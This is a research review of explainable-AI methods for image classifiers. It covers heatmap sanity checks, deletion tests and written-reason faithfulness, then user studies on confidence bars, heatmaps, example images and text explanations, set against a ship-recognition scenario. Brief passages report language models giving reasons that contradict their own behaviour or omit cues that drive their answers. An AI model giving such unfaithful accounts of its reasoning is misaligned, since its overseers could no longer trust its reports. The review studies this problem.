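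If the agent's tone depends on the classifier's confidence, it also depends on how well that confidence is calibrated. Suppose the voice rises whenever confidence is below 85%. The agent would announce the warship in a steady voice with the uncalibrated figure of 94%, but its voice would rise with the calibrated figure of 80%. A printed "94%" would be just as wrong, but an operator could learn from experience that it means about 80%. The operator couldn't make the same correction with a two-tone voice, because 86% and 99% would sound the same.

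Researchers can test whether an agent's varying tone is faithful to the classifier by checking whether it matches how often the labels are right. This test does not apply to a fixed smile, which does not depend on the classifier, but an operator might still take the smile as a sign of confidence.

### Randomising the classifier

One way to test a heatmap is to damage the classifier and see whether the heatmap changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and redrew the heatmaps at each stage. A heatmap that stays the same cannot depend on what the network learned.

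Grad-CAM passed the check because its maps changed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which produce finer detail, failed because their maps hardly changed. Those maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training. A crisp outline of a gun turret could therefore look convincing even if the network could not recognise a ship.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits, even though these networks labelled new images no better than chance.

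Later work found problems with the check. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result depends on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when tested on specially built images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that maps of pure noise score very well because random maps do not resemble each other. They point out that randomising the last layers leaves the early ones intact. If those early layers do not respond to a patch of sea, a faithful heatmap should leave the sea blank both before and after randomisation.

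So the check can give reason to doubt a method, but it cannot rank methods. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied it to a classifier of crop diseases, using 40 images. When only the final layer was randomised, the new heatmaps correlated with the originals at 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from several noisy copies of a picture. *FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails. By Binder and colleagues' argument, some similarity should remain when the early layers are intact, so 0.75 is a good reason to run another kind of test but is not enough to establish that SmoothGrad partly fails.

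### Removing the bright areas

A deletion test hides the parts of a picture that a heatmap marks brightest. If the heatmap is faithful, the classifier's confidence should drop quickly. An insertion test does the reverse, starting from an empty picture and restoring the brightest parts first. The results of both tests depend on how researchers hide parts of the picture.

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared seven heatmap methods on a classifier of breast MRI scans. They hid patches of the scans in several ways, including painting them black and attention masking, which makes the network leave the patches out of its calculations. They measured the area under the curve of the classifier's confidence as they hid more patches. A smaller area means that confidence fell faster.

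| Order in which patches disappear | Painted black | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the heatmaps barely beat a random order. Poolpol and colleagues think this is because the patched scans looked unlike anything in the training data, so confidence fell wherever the patches were. With attention masking, all three methods in the table clearly beat a random order. Which of the two best methods scored higher depended on how patches were hidden, but the scores were too close for this to matter much. The choice of masking matters more, because a designer who tested only with black patches could wrongly conclude that every heatmap was useless. The classifier was right about only 57% of the scans, so the ranking may differ for a more accurate one.

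Reducing clutter can also make a heatmap less faithful. A small, sharp heatmap covers less of the ship but may leave out areas that the classifier used. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compared Grad-CAM with its variant Grad-CAM++ on 200 images of hand signs. The Grad-CAM++ maps fitted tightly around the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and a little beyond. When the network was given only the area marked by Grad-CAM++, its confidence fell by 97% on average, compared with 54% for Grad-CAM.

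That comparison favours large maps, which leave more of the picture visible, and *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) avoids the measure because of a known flaw. But Grad-CAM also did better on the deletion and insertion tests, so the tidier heatmap seems to have been less faithful in this case.

### Comparing heatmaps with the areas people use

Another test is whether the heatmap marks the area an expert would. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, applied this test to 1,345 mammograms showing cancers that radiologists had outlined. A heatmap counted as a hit if its brightest point fell within 5 mm of the outline. Grad-CAM hit 44% of the cancers in dense breasts, where white tissue can hide them, and 58% in other breasts.

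A heatmap can miss the object for more than one reason. *SVD-Fusion CAM* points out that an outline shows where the object is, but the classifier may have used something else. If a ship classifier relies on the wake, a faithful heatmap will highlight the wake instead of the ship and score badly against the ship's outline.

Jaheen therefore also tested the classifiers by filling in each cancer to look like the surrounding tissue and measuring how far the score dropped. Compared with the drop from filling in other areas, this drop was smaller in dense breasts, so the classifiers relied less on the cancer there. Some of the heatmaps that missed the cancer probably showed correctly that the classifier had relied on the wrong area. The types of cancer also differed between the groups. After Jaheen adjusted for this and other differences, the gap in Grad-CAM's hits fell from 14 to 8 per 100 cancers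 and was no longer significant once corrected for the number of tests.

*Interpretability is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2024) compared heatmaps with the areas of a picture that people use. Only 5% of each picture was visible, selected by where people had looked, by outlines they had drawn, or by one of two heatmap methods, Grad-CAM and XRAI. In the first experiment, 24 people judged whether each fragment matched a label such as "lighthouse". For pictures of objects, they made errors on 3.1% of the fragments based on gaze, 4.2% of those based on drawings, 9.2% of those from XRAI and 11.9% of those from Grad-CAM.

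The better heatmap method depended on the type of picture. In a second, harder experiment, people's error rate for objects was 15.0% with Grad-CAM and 7.5% with XRAI, but for indoor scenes it was 6.0% with Grad-CAM and 16.2% with XRAI. A method that works well for ships at sea may therefore work badly in a crowded harbour.

The network also classified the fragments. For objects, the right label was among its top five guesses for 80% of the drawn fragments, 50% of the XRAI fragments and 30% of the Grad-CAM fragments. Surprisingly, human drawings helped the network more than heatmaps of its own workings. However, the hidden areas were blacked out, the same method that gave misleading results on the MRI scans. For indoor scenes, the network failed on every fragment, so the test could not distinguish between the methods.

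### Testing written reasons

Researchers can test a written reason by changing the feature it mentions and running the model again. If the reason for "warship" is a gun turret, they can edit out the turret. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, automated this test for 120 pictures with questions. One model extracted the feature cited in the reason, an image editor altered it, and a language model judged whether the new answer and the new reason fitted the change. A reason scored 1 only if both did. Average scores ranged from 0.44 for Llama 3.2 Vision to 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

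These scores are rough. When Ding and colleagues used a different model to extract features and judge the answers, Gemini's score fell from 0.67 to 0.56. The test can also be too strict when several features support a label. A warship without its turret still has a radar tower, so a good classifier should keep the label but stop citing the turret.

*Believing without Seeing* (2025) uses a simpler check, in which a model turns the reason into questions about the picture and then answers them. This could show that a reason mentions a turret that is not in the picture, but not whether a turret that is there affected the label.

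Some tests compare a model's stated rule with what it does. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) asked models what share of an object must be a given colour for the object to count as that colour, then showed them partly coloured drawings. For objects that have a typical colour, GPT-5-mini broke its stated rule in nearly 60% of cases. In one example, it set a threshold of 50% and identified an apple as mostly white, but still labelled it red. It could estimate the coloured share accurately, so poor vision does not explain the result.

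Nemitz and colleagues also tested 173 people and concluded that they largely followed their rules. This depends on a generous reading of the results, because people asked for their rule at the start gave an average threshold of 60% but began calling objects coloured at about 33%. The researchers attribute this gap to people overestimating how much colour they saw. A clearer difference between people and the models is that people treated apples and abstract shapes alike, while the models broke their rules more often for familiar objects. A ship classifier might similarly give a sensible rule about turrets and then label a grey hull a warship because most grey ships in its training data were warships.

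Models also underestimate how often missing evidence would change their answers. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) gave ten models part of the evidence, such as a film's poster without its plot summary, had them predict their answers with the rest, and then supplied it. In 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and missing evidence, answers changed more often than the models had predicted. The median rate of change was 70% on the film genre task, while the median predicted rate was below 10% on every task.

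This is partly due to the wording of the prompt, which mentioned that repeating the same answer was normal. When Javadov and colleagues removed this cue for two models, the median predicted rate for films rose from 10% to 32%, but predictions were still usually too low. This gives the ship operator a reason to doubt a sentence such as "the visible part of the ship is enough to identify it" when haze hides the stern.

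A model asked to write out its reasoning before it answers may still give an incomplete account. As Javadov and colleagues note, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) found that models can omit cues that demonstrably drive their answers.

### Why a faithful explanation may not help

Suppose a classifier again mistakes glare for a gun turret, and a perfectly faithful heatmap marks the glare. One operator might see that the classifier relied on glare and reject the label, while another might see a bright patch where a turret should be and accept it. The heatmap is equally faithful in both cases, so a test without operators cannot predict which decision will be more common.

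*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly points out that a method can pass the randomisation checks and still be uninformative for the task. There is also some direct evidence that more faithful explanations are not always more useful. *Interpretability is in the Eye of the Beholder* describes an earlier experiment with four heatmap methods, in which the results of automated faithfulness measures did not match how well people classified the marked areas.

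Faithfulness scores are usually averages over many images, and the classifier may be right about most of them. An operator needs the most help with the wrong labels, which may be too few to affect the average. The scores also leave out assessment time. A printout of every number in the network's last layer would be completely faithful, but an operator would not have time to read it between ships.

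## Experiments on bars, icons, percentages and heatmaps

Several research groups have asked people to judge a classifier's labels with and without a graphical explanation. The explanations often changed how long people took and which display they liked best, but less often changed which labels they accepted.

### Four ways to show confidence

Ingram and colleagues compared a plain label with three confidence displays: a percentage, a bar graph of the five most probable labels, and a label coloured red, yellow or green. All 74 participants used each of the four displays for 40 photographs. The classifier was AlexNet, a neural network from 2012. The researchers chose the 160 photographs so that half of its labels were right. They also cropped half of the photographs and blurred them on the participants' screens to make the labels harder to check.

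For each photograph, participants first rated how familiar its contents were. The label then appeared, and they used two more sliders to rate its accuracy and their trust in the classifier. Finally, they kept the label or typed a new one.

| Display | Mean trust (0–100) | Labels kept | Time per photograph | Chosen as favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence shown | 44.7 | 46.2% | 16.4 s | 7% |
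| Coloured label | 45.6 | 45.3% | 17.1 s | 17% |
| Percentage | 47.5 | 46.2% | 18.2 s | 26% |
| Bar graph of five labels | 45.3 | 47.3% | 19.2 s | 50% |

Trust did not differ reliably between the displays. The share of labels participants kept differed slightly in an overall test, but no two displays differed reliably after correction for multiple comparisons. A display could help participants keep more correct labels and reject more wrong ones without changing this share, but Ingram and colleagues tested for this pattern and did not find it.

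The confidence displays did not help participants choose which labels to keep on the blurred photographs either, even though performance there had a lot of room to improve. Participants kept 60% of the right labels and 31% of the wrong ones on blurred photographs, compared with 87% and 7% on clear ones. If these were one operator's hit and false-alarm rates, d′ would be about 0.7 for blurred photographs and 2.6 for clear ones.

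Only the bar graph was reliably slower than the plain label. It was also 1.1 seconds slower than the percentage, but it showed four more labels. An average reader needs about a second to read four words, so the extra labels could account for the whole difference.

The times also include three slider ratings and any typing, so they are much longer than an operator would need to accept or reject a label. If these extra steps took 10 of the 16.4 seconds, for example, the bar graph would have lengthened the judgement itself from 6.4 to 9.2 seconds, or by over 40%. Participants saw one photograph at a time, so the experiment could not test whether colour helps an operator find one doubtful label among many, which is its main predicted advantage.

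### Adding a heatmap

*Calibrating Trust Between Humans and Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ingram, 2023) describes a follow-up with 49 participants, 240 new photographs and a different network, SqueezeNet. The classifier was now right on 90% of the photographs in half the blocks and on 60% in the others. Participants saw the label alone, the label with its confidence, the label with a Grad-CAM heatmap, or all three. The confidence display combined the percentage with the five-label bar graph. Participants also used a new slider to indicate whether the classifier's decision made sense, regardless of whether it was right.

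| Added to the label | Mean trust (0–100) | Self-rated understanding (0–100) | Labels left unchanged | Time per photograph | Chosen as favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.6 | 68.7 | 73.3% | 17.6 s | 16% |
| Confidence | 65.3 | 71.4 | 72.5% | 20.3 s | 31% |
| Heatmap | 63.5 | 71.8 | 73.2% | 19.2 s | 8% |
| Both | 65.4 | 71.9 | 72.9% | 20.7 s | 45% |

Trust again did not differ reliably between the displays. Self-rated understanding did, but it was reliably higher than with the plain label only when the heatmap was shown without the confidence display. Average understanding was almost the same when the two were shown together, so there is no good reason to think that the confidence display reduced the heatmap's benefit.

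The heatmap raised participants' ratings of their understanding most when the label was wrong. In the 90% blocks, the average rating rose from 35.6 to 45.1 for wrong labels and from 80.6 to 82.3 for right ones. Operators most need help with wrong labels, but a high rating meant only that the mistake made sense to the participant, who might still have accepted the label. The slider also did not test whether participants knew what the classifier had relied on. Ingram suggests that the heatmap may simply have shown them whether the classifier had found the object, which a box around the object could also do.

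The confidence display slowed participants by 2.7 seconds, the heatmap by 1.6, and the two together by 3.1, less than the sum of the separate delays. Participants may have taken in both at once or ignored part of the display. As in the first experiment, their NASA-TLX ratings did not reliably reflect the extra time.

The additions may have affected trust. In the 60% blocks, average trust was 52.1 with the plain label and 56.9 with both additions, while in the 90% blocks it was about a point lower with both. This difference in effect between the blocks narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), but the Covid-19 pandemic had cut recruitment short, so the experiment could have missed a real effect. Such an effect would not clearly be desirable, because the additions did not make trust follow the classifier's accuracy more closely. In the 60% blocks, trust rose by about 4 points on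 correctly labelled photographs and about 6 on wrongly labelled ones.

### Predicting what a classifier will do

A stricter test of interpretability is to ask people to predict what the classifier will do with a new image. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, gave this task to 64 people with technical backgrounds. Participants predicted whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. Beside each photograph they saw 12 similar ones, with the network's results. The network had found the animal in six of these, missed it in three, and reported it in three where it was absent.

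Half of the participants also saw heatmaps of the 12 examples. The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that traces a label's score back through the network to individual pixels. Separately, half of the participants saw bar charts of the network's ten highest scores for each example.

Participants with heatmaps predicted 60.7% of the results correctly, compared with 55.1% for those without. This gain of less than one photograph in 14 was only just significant (p = 0.045). The bar charts had no reliable effect. Neither heatmaps nor bar charts made participants more confident in their predictions.

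Participants predicted correctly about 79% of the time when the network had recognised the animal, but less than half of the time when it had made a mistake. They expected the network to be right in 67% of cases, but it was right in only 43%. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from this breakdown, because they did not fully balance the order of the photographs and included none in which the network correctly reported no animal.

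The heatmaps also changed what participants noticed. When asked what the network responded to, participants with heatmaps mostly named things a heatmap can mark, such as legs and ears. These made up 84% of the features they mentioned, compared with 55% for participants without heatmaps, who more often mentioned colour and background. This focus could mislead people if a mistake is caused by poor contrast across the whole image, which a heatmap cannot mark. When the network had missed an animal, the heatmap usually highlighted very little, so it would give little help to an operator worried about missed warships.

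This task was harder than the ship operator's in one respect, because participants saw heatmaps only for the examples and had to work out what they implied for a new photograph, while the operator would see a heatmap of the ship in question. The small gain suggests that people learn little about a classifier's general behaviour from a handful of heatmaps, but it does not show that a heatmap of the current ship would be of little use.

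### Showing similar examples

A classifier can also explain a label with pictures of similar items from its training data. *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users' Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 33 staff members of a US national laboratory. A classifier named the species of a leaf, and participants decided whether to follow its answer. The explanation showed training leaves of the species the classifier had named and similar leaves of other species, all with their correct names.

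The researchers arranged these leaves in three ways. The grid had a column for each species. The tree put the new leaf at the top and linked it through similar leaves to leaves of other species. The graph added more links between similar leaves and spread the leaves across the screen. Each leaf appeared either as a photograph or as a rose chart, a circular chart with a petal for each of the 14 measurements the classifier used. Each type of picture also had a condition without an explanation.

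Participants judged 27 leaves in each condition. The classifier identified 20 of them correctly, so a participant who always followed it would have been correct 74% of the time. After each decision, participants learned whether the classifier had been right.

Every explanation increased the share of correct decisions, in which participants followed right recommendations or rejected wrong ones. For example, Yang and colleagues report an improvement of 0.84 standard deviations over no explanation. With photographs, participants almost always decided correctly. Rose charts also reduced over-reliance but had no clear effect on how often participants rejected right recommendations.

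The choice between photographs and rose charts mattered much more than the layout. Photographs beat rose charts by 1.90 standard deviations, while the three layouts of photographs led to similar decisions. With rose charts, the tree and graph led to better decisions than the grid, possibly because the links made up for the charts being hard to compare.

Participants still noticed clutter. They rated the grid of photographs more helpful than the tree, and the tree more helpful than the graph. One said the graph "required too much interpretation", and another had to search it for the new leaf and then jump around the screen to make comparisons. Leaves in the graph could also overlap. With photographs, though, this clutter did not noticeably worsen decisions, so judging the displays by their helpfulness ratings would have exaggerated its effect on decisions.

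These are the best results of any experiment in this section, but explaining the classifier may have contributed little to them. Most people cannot name many leaf species, but they can easily see whether two leaves look alike. The display gave participants correctly labelled leaves to compare, as a field guide would. No group received a field guide without the classifier's explanation, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of the labelled leaves from that of the explanation. Photographs also showed details that the 14 measurements left out, which partly explains their advantage over rose charts.

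### Heatmaps and examples in baggage screening

Examples worked less well in an experiment on airport security. In *Impact of EXplainable AI on Trust Evolution with AI Error Severity*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) analysed results from 280 people who checked X-ray images of bags with help from an AI system. The system looked for six kinds of object, including guns, knives and scissors. Participants said whether they agreed with its result. They could then open the bag to see the correct answer, but this added a 10-second delay. A 30-minute limit and a bonus for each correct decision encouraged them to be quick and careful.

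Each participant saw 39 bags. The system was right about the first 12, wrong about the next three and right about the last 24. The three mistakes were false alarms for some participants and missed objects for others. Some participants received a heatmap, some saw two similar objects from the training data, and some had no explanation. Among those with explanations, one group received them for every bag, another only for difficult bags, and another only on request.

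When the system was wrong, the odds that participants agreed with it were 70% lower with heatmaps than with examples. Participants also made more correct decisions with heatmaps. When the system was right, they agreed with it about equally often in both formats, so the examples had no benefit that offset the extra mistakes.

The examples may have misled people because they came only from the class the system had predicted. If the system misclassified a harmless object as a knife, the participant saw two real knives, which could make the mistake look convincing. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, also showed leaves of other species, so participants could see when another species was a better match. Wang and colleagues suggest that this difference could explain why their examples did worse than those in earlier research.

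In the baggage-screening comparison that included people without explanations, neither heatmaps nor examples reliably changed the accuracy of decisions. The difference between the formats therefore doesn't show that heatmaps helped, because the examples may have done harm.

The design also makes the cause hard to identify. The three bags that the system got wrong were all easy, so participants who received explanations only for difficult bags saw none for these. When the system missed an object, the explanation was a sentence saying it had found nothing suspicious, because there was no detected object to highlight or compare. Participants therefore made many of the judgements behind the result without a graphical explanation of the bag they were judging. Some of the difference may have come from habits they formed on earlier bags.

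The timing of explanations affected trust but not accuracy. Participants who requested explanations trusted the system more than those who received one for every bag. Wang and colleagues suggest that constant explanations may have overloaded people or drawn attention to the system's flaws. Explanations on request would also keep a monitoring screen clearer, but an operator who is confident in a wrong label may not ask for one.

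### Why performance matters more than format

In both of Ingram's experiments, the classifier's performance affected trust far more than the display did. In the first, average trust was 48 points higher for correct labels than for wrong ones on clear photographs, but differed by no more than 3 points between the four displays. In the follow-up, trust averaged about 74 in the 90% blocks and 55 in the 60% blocks, and differed by no more than 2 points between displays.

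Trust ratings stayed stable partly because participants rated the classifier as a whole, and a bar graph does not make a classifier more accurate. Someone with perfectly calibrated trust would give a classifier that is right 60% of the time the same overall rating with any display. A good confidence display should help people decide which labels to accept, so stable trust ratings are weak evidence against the bar graph. Stronger evidence is that the graph did not help participants choose between right and wrong labels in the first experiment.

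Participants could also usually see whether a label was right. When a photograph clearly shows a dog but is labelled "teapot", a confidence of 60% adds little. Raising accuracy from 60% to 90% is also a larger change than adding a percentage beside a label. A display that corrected a serious misunderstanding could affect trust more.

However, trust ratings depend on more than accuracy. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, showed 364 people 14 images labelled by a classifier. Participants imagined that they were either looking for military threats or protecting children from harmful images on social media. The classifier made either no mistakes or a single false alarm, which came first, last or at a random point. A separate group of 117 people rated some false alarms as more serious than others.

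At the end, participants rated their trust from 1 to 5. Trust averaged 2.72 when a serious mistake came last and 3.35 when a minor one did, although the classifier got 13 of the 14 images right in both cases. One participant explained, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Individual conditions differed significantly only in the military setting.

The effects were modest. Freel and colleagues give an effect size of 0.04 for severity, which would mean that severity explained about 4% of the variation in trust that the other factors did not explain. But their test statistic implies only about 1%. When they left out the groups that saw no mistakes, the combined effect of severity and timing was no longer significant (p = 0.08). Participants rated their trust straight after the last image, when a late mistake was still fresh in their minds. In the baggage experiment, where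 24 correct results followed the three mistakes, most measures of trust were higher at the end than at the start.

The results from Freel and colleagues show a risk for experiments that judge displays by trust ratings, although they cannot show how much format matters because the display did not vary. Trust ratings for the two late mistakes differed by 0.63, about 16% of the scale's range, while the largest difference between displays in Ingram's first experiment was under 3%. If one display had happened to end with a serious mistake, its rating could have fallen because of that mistake rather than its format. Ingram and colleagues reduced this risk by randomising the order of the photographs.

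### Did weak classifiers and easy images hide a benefit?

Ingram and colleagues suggest three reasons why their confidence displays did not increase trust. First, participants may have had trouble reading formats such as the bar graph. This remains possible because the experiment did not test how well they understood the displays. Second, the classifier was wrong so often that its mistakes may have outweighed any benefit of the displays. Third, participants may have found the photographs easy enough to label without help.

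The follow-up is evidence against the idea that the classifier's frequent mistakes hid a benefit. Trust did not differ reliably between displays, whether the classifier was right on 90% or 60% of the photographs. Ingram replies that trust in the 90% blocks may have been too close to the top of the scale to rise further, but it averaged about 74 out of 100, and the 60% blocks left much more room. Yang's results are also evidence against the idea that frequent mistakes hid a benefit. Explanations greatly improved decisions there even though the leaf classifier was right on only 74% of the leaves, almost the same as the 75% average in Ingram's follow-up.

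The way researchers chose the photographs could also have hidden a benefit. Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time overall, and of every 100 labels it gives with 80% confidence, 80 are right and 20 are wrong. To build a test in which half of all labels are wrong, researchers could keep every wrong label and only one in four of the right ones. That would leave 20 right and 20 wrong labels at this level of confidence, so labels shown with "80%" would be right only half of the time.

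Participants could still benefit if labels with higher confidence were more likely to be right, but they would have to learn what the confidence figures meant. This would be especially hard in the follow-up, where the same figure could mean different things in the 90% and 60% blocks. The published averages also do not show how much the classifier's confidence differed between right and wrong labels in either experiment, and no format could have made the confidence useful if it barely differed.

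The argument about easy images has more support. In a pilot for the baggage experiment, people without AI help answered correctly 91.3% of the time. The system was right on 92.3% of the bags in the main experiment, so participants could do well by trusting either themselves or the system, and an explanation could add little. Wang and colleagues also chose mistakes that were easy to spot so that participants would notice them. Operators need an explanation more when a mistake is hard to see, and their experiment did not test such mistakes.

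But difficulty alone does not make a display useful. Participants made many mistakes on the blurred photographs, and confidence displays still did not help. This is probably because a percentage, unlike the photographs in the leaf experiment, gives the operator nothing to check against the image. If the classifier is 60% sure that a blurred shape is a boat, a participant who cannot make out the shape still has to guess. A participant who sees a photograph of the proposed leaf beside photographs of its closest rivals can compare them and find the mistake. For the ship operator, this would mean showing typical merchant ships as well as warships when the classifier's label is "warship", which would make the screen more crowded.

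## Experiments that compare pictures with written explanations

A written reason can include things that bars and heatmaps leave out, such as which feature the classifier supposedly recognised. People often prefer written reasons to heatmaps, but it is less clear that they make better decisions with them. In an experiment with chest X-rays, clinicians accepted more wrong labels when they were given text than when they were given heatmaps.

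### Chest X-rays with a heatmap, a sentence or both

Kayser and colleagues tested the X-ray system whose text generator learned from radiologists' reports. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students, mostly from the UK and Romania, who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. The researchers wanted people who knew enough to question the system but might still benefit from its help.

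Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: no explanation, a Grad-CAM heatmap, a written explanation, or both. For each X-ray, the system suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The suggestion was right for 70% of the X-rays. Participants thought they were using a different AI model in each condition, but the same classifier produced all the suggestions. The top fifth of performers earned double pay as an incentive to be careful.

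| Explanation | Time per X-ray | Average preference rank (1 = best) | Ranked first by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 s | 2.98 | 14.4% |
| Heatmap | 39.6 s | 3.11 | 6.7% |
| Text | 42.8 s | 1.85 | 38.9% |
| Both | 43.1 s | 2.05 | 40.0% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. When the suggestion was wrong, however, accuracy with text was 6.2 percentage points lower than with heatmaps and 7.3 points lower than with text and heatmaps together.

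Participants could do worse on wrong suggestions with text without lowering their overall accuracy because they also accepted more right ones. Wrong suggestions made up 30% of the total, so a 6.2-point drop in accuracy on them lowers overall accuracy by about 1.9 points. A 2.7-point gain on the other 70% would offset this. Together, these changes would raise the share of suggestions people accepted by about 3.7 points. This is close to the observed rise, as participants agreed with the system 67.3% of the time with text and 63.8% on average with the other types of explanation.

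In signal detection terms, text seems mainly to have lowered c, the amount of evidence people needed before accepting a label, and to have had little effect on d′, their ability to tell correct labels from incorrect ones. The agreement rates alone would not have shown a problem, because a perfect clinician would have agreed with 70% of the suggestions, which makes 67.3% look better than 63.8%.

If 95% of the suggestions were right and the two effects stayed the same size, text would raise overall accuracy by about 2.3 points compared with heatmaps, although clinicians would still accept more of the wrong suggestions.

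The decision times are close to what one would expect from reading speeds. Text added 6.8 seconds, enough for an average reader to read 27 words, while the heatmap added 3.6 seconds. Over 40 labels, text adds about four and a half minutes and heatmaps about two and a half. Adding a heatmap to the text took only 0.3 seconds more, not a reliable difference. A designer who has decided to show text can therefore add a heatmap with almost no increase in decision time, though it may add clutter.

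### When the advice is right and the explanation is wrong

Kayser and colleagues used the radiologists' 1-to-7 ratings of factual correctness to divide the explanations into a more correct half and a less correct half. Explanations from either half could accompany a right or a wrong suggestion, which gave four combinations. They illustrated each combination with one X-ray.

| Suggestion | Explanation | Name for the combination | Example | Effect on clinicians in the example |
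|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Less correct | Revealing | The system suggested atelectasis, a partly collapsed lung | The poor explanations helped them notice the mistake |
| Right | Less correct | Confusing | The system identified aspiration, in which material has entered the lungs | They did worse than with no explanation |
| Wrong | More correct | Misleading | The system suggested bleeding in the lungs | The explanations led them to agree with the mistake |
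| Right | More correct | Convincing | The system identified pneumonia | They did well, especially with text |

Kayser and colleagues call revealing and convincing explanations insightful because both push the clinician towards the right decision. They call the other two kinds deceptive. The names refer to an explanation's likely effect, not to any intent to deceive.

When explanations were insightful, accuracy with both text and a heatmap was 6.3 percentage points higher than with no explanation, 4.5 points higher than with a heatmap alone and 7.1 points higher than with text alone. The statistical model estimated 76.5% accuracy for insightful text alone, which puts accuracy with both formats at about 84%.

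When explanations were deceptive, accuracy fell by 4.9 points with heatmaps and by 3.9 points with both formats, although the second drop narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). These losses help explain why combining the formats did not improve overall accuracy. A designer can't reserve the combination for insightful explanations, because identifying them requires knowing whether the suggestion is right.

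The quality of the explanation mattered less with text, and participants tended to accept the suggestion even when the sentence contained mistakes. With misleading explanations, they were 10.1% more likely to agree with a wrong suggestion when they saw text than when they saw no explanation. The same tendency helped them when the suggestion was right. If a right suggestion came with a confusing explanation, accuracy was 6.6 points higher with text than with heatmaps and 5.7 points higher than with text and heatmaps together.

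A bad heatmap may be easier to notice than a bad sentence. If the system suggests pneumonia and the heatmap highlights a shoulder, the mistake is obvious, but a fluent sentence about a shadow at the base of the lung sounds plausible to a reader who can't tell whether the shadow is there. Participants' ratings support the claim about heatmaps. When participants correctly rejected a suggestion, they rated less correct heatmaps as more useful, but they did not do the same for text. Showing both formats may help because a clinician can check whether the heatmap highlights the area the sentence describes. The experiment did not test whether clinicians did this.

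More correct explanations helped clinicians when the suggestion was right but hindered them when it was wrong. A ship classifier that described foredecks more accurately could therefore make its wrong "warship" labels harder to catch.

Some of these differences are uncertain because Kayser and colleagues made many comparisons. After they corrected for this, several effects were no longer significant, but combining formats still had a benefit when explanations were insightful.

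### Why preferences were a poor guide

In the final survey, participants rated text highest on all five qualities, including how understandable and trustworthy each system was. They also thought the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the model with text, although the two were equally accurate. But they caught the fewest mistakes with text, which a hospital would probably choose if it asked these clinicians which format they preferred.

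The average ranks make the options look further apart than they were. Slightly more people ranked the combination first than ranked text first, but 8.9% ranked the combination last, compared with 2.2% for text. This made text the safest choice for pleasing everyone. Heatmaps had a worse average rank than no explanation, but more people ranked the system without explanations last than ranked heatmaps last.

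Participants rated an explanation as more useful when they had judged the X-ray correctly, and this link was about equally strong across formats. The ratings were unreliable mainly for comparing formats, because participants scored text higher whether or not it had helped them.

The experiment compared two realistic displays that contained different information. Unlike a heatmap, a sentence could describe the size and severity of a finding, how certain it was and what else might explain it. Text might have led to different decisions because it was text or because it contained this extra detail.

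### Keeping the information equal

To separate format from content, researchers must write out exactly what a picture shows. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) did this for a simulated self-driving car in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*. The car followed a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no questions in which each answer leads to another question or to an action. Each action came after three questions, so the full tree had eight endings.

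The 231 participants saw the car's rules in one of four forms: a tree diagram, a paragraph, a simpler and better laid out version of the paragraph, or a short computer program. They watched four clips of the car on a motorway and predicted what it would do next, first without the explanation and then with it.

Out of four clips, people who saw the tree predicted about 1.1 more correctly than those who read the basic paragraph, and 1.3 more than those who read the simplified one. Yet participants rated the simplified paragraph as significantly more useful than the tree. The format did not reliably affect their trust ratings.

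Larkin and Simon's theory of diagrams predicts this result. A reader can follow one branch of the tree and ignore the rest, but has to search the paragraph for the sentence that fits the situation. The advantage came from the drawing, because all four explanations contained the same rules.

However, the participants were learning how the car behaved in general rather than checking one label. A tree might work best for a ship operator who had to learn every rule a classifier used. To check the label on a single ship, the operator needs only one branch, which a designer could write as a short sentence such as "Warship, because there is a turret forward and no cargo on deck." The tree might then lose much of its advantage.

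Another pair of online experiments compared three kinds of explanation, each in graphical and written form. Participants predicted a defendant's risk of reoffending or a patient's weight category, with help from a classifier that was correct for 67% of defendants and 78% of patients. The explanations gave either the weight of each factor, a rule that was enough to produce the prediction, or the changes that would have altered it. Participants saw one of these kinds, drawn as bars or written as a bulleted list, and then picked the factors they thought the classifier had used.

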